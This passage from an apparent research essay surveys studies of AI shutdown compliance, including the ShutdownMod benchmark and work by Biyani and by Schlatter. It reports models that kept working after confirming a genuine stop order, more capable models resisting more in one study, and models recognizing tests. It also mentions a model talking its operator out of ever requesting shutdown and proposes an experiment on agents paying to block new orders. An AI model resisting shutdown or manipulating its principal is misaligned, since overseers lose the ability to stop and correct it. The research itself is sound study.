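These explanations fit least well when a model confirmed that the request was genuine and still did not stop. Such cases made up 61% of the failures in the developer sessions, or fewer than 1 in 100 of all responses there. Some of these models were trying to finish or submit their work first. In all three settings, failures were rarest when the models were told that the task itself had been cancelled. This suggests that the order to do the task was still competing with the order to stop, much as Monday's order for vegetables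 competed with Tuesday's request for cake. Training that rewards finished tasks could make a model keep working even if it has no stable preferences about its own future. Biyani and colleagues also acknowledge that the reasons a model gives may not be what caused its behaviour.

The two studies don't show a consistent relationship between capability and deference. In Schlatter and colleagues' experiment, the most capable models resisted most. In *ShutdownMod*, however, GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 failed to stop at most 0.3% of the time in every setting with a signature check, and the relatively small Qwen model did worst overall. Developers also train models to follow instructions, so a trend in either direction could reflect that training instead of growing coherence. *ShutdownMod* does not cover newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4.

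Low rates in tests could also mean that models recognize the tests. Biyani and colleagues had other models estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The benchmark transcripts scored about 0.95 or higher, while the developer sessions scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 for real use. By this measure, the developer sessions looked about as much like tests as real use did, and models still complied nearly every time.

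### Testing an agent with changing orders

None of these studies gives a model a changing series of orders and measures how much it can lose as a result. *ShutdownMod* includes one change, from working to stopping, and begins only when the new order arrives. Biyani and colleagues point out that a model that talked its operator out of ever asking for a shutdown would count as fully compliant.

An experiment based on the hallway example could separate designs that such tests fail to distinguish. Suppose a model is working under order R, with a 50% chance that order L will come, and the experimenter makes three offers on separate occasions. With the earlier numbers, the designs would respond as follows.

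| Design | Give up 2 units to block a new order | Give up 1 unit to steer the principal towards R | Give up 1 unit to repair a broken receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order-tracking, with foresight | yes | yes | no |
| Obedience-valuing | no | yes | yes |
| Compensated by a recalculated bonus | no | no | no |
| Gap between orders, with Neutrality+ | no | no | yes |

The experimenter could then switch the order back and forth, offer a trade after each switch, and record the model's and the principal's losses separately. The losses would have to be measured in something the model actually works for. Given Zhou and Ackerman's results, points in the task would probably be better than a promised donation to a cause the model says it likes.
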